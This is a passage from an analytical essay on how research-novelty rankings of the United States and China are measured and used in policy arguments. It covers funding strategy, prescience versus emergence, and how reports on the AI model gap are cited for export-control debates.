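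Better evidence comes from individual scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The Howard Hughes scientists produced more highly cited papers, more failures and more new keywords, so funding that tolerates failure probably encourages original work. To judge whether it explains a gap between the United States and China, one would need to know how much of each country's research gets such funding, and what happens to prescience when a country changes its funding rules.

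Lockhart and colleagues describe the choice between the strategies in terms of statistical testing. Following emerging trends means funding fewer failures, while leaving researchers free means missing fewer good ideas. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, of which 20 would succeed. A cautious funder might back 10 and see 8 succeed. A generous one might back 60 and see 18 succeed. The cautious funder has the higher success rate, at 80 percent against 30, but misses 12 good projects instead of 2. The novelty data can't show which kind of funder either country resembles, because proposals that got no money left no papers.

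They also say that optimising for one strategy can erode the other, and cite as evidence that China's emergence rose while its rate of prescience stayed flat or improved modestly. If there were a strong trade-off, China's prescience should have fallen.

### How a ranking feeds claims of a race

The policy advice has also changed less than the findings. Evans's earlier summary reported that the United States was neglecting prescient research, and recommended high-risk funding to help it compete in emerging areas. The 2026 paper reports that the United States leads in prescient research, and recommends high-risk funding to produce such research. For emerging areas, it now recommends central planning and large teams. High-risk funding may well be a good idea, but one can't cite the rankings as the reason for it if the recommendation stays the same when they reverse.

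According to the summary, its patterns "promise to shape the structure of technological leadership for decades". In their abstract, Lockhart and colleagues make almost the same prediction about quite different patterns. Such a forecast needs evidence of how past scores related to later technological leadership, which neither document offers.

Measurements of the model gap can also be used to support opposing policies. In July 2026, when the gap looked small, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads because of Chinese advances. By late November, Ahmed was writing about the threat to Beijing's ambitions. A supporter of export controls could cite the July article to argue that China was too close and the November article to argue that the controls were working. An opponent could cite the first to argue that the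 controls had failed and the second to argue that China was too far behind for them to be necessary.

Novelty rankings can support even more policy arguments, because different indicators can put different countries ahead. It is hard to think of a result that would persuade either government to compete less. An American official who wants a larger research budget can cite China's lead in emergence, and one who wants to restrict collaboration can cite the American lead in prescience as something to protect. A Chinese official can cite the same two results to show that the country's strategy is working, or that it needs to spend more on original science.

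Analysts rank countries by their share of the most novel papers, and one country's share can rise only if the combined share of the others falls, at least when each paper counts once. If American and Chinese researchers both doubled their output of important ideas, their shares could stay the same. Fang and colleagues warn that restrictions on collaboration, hiring and access to technology may slow innovation generally as well as its spread, and a comparison of shares would not show that loss.
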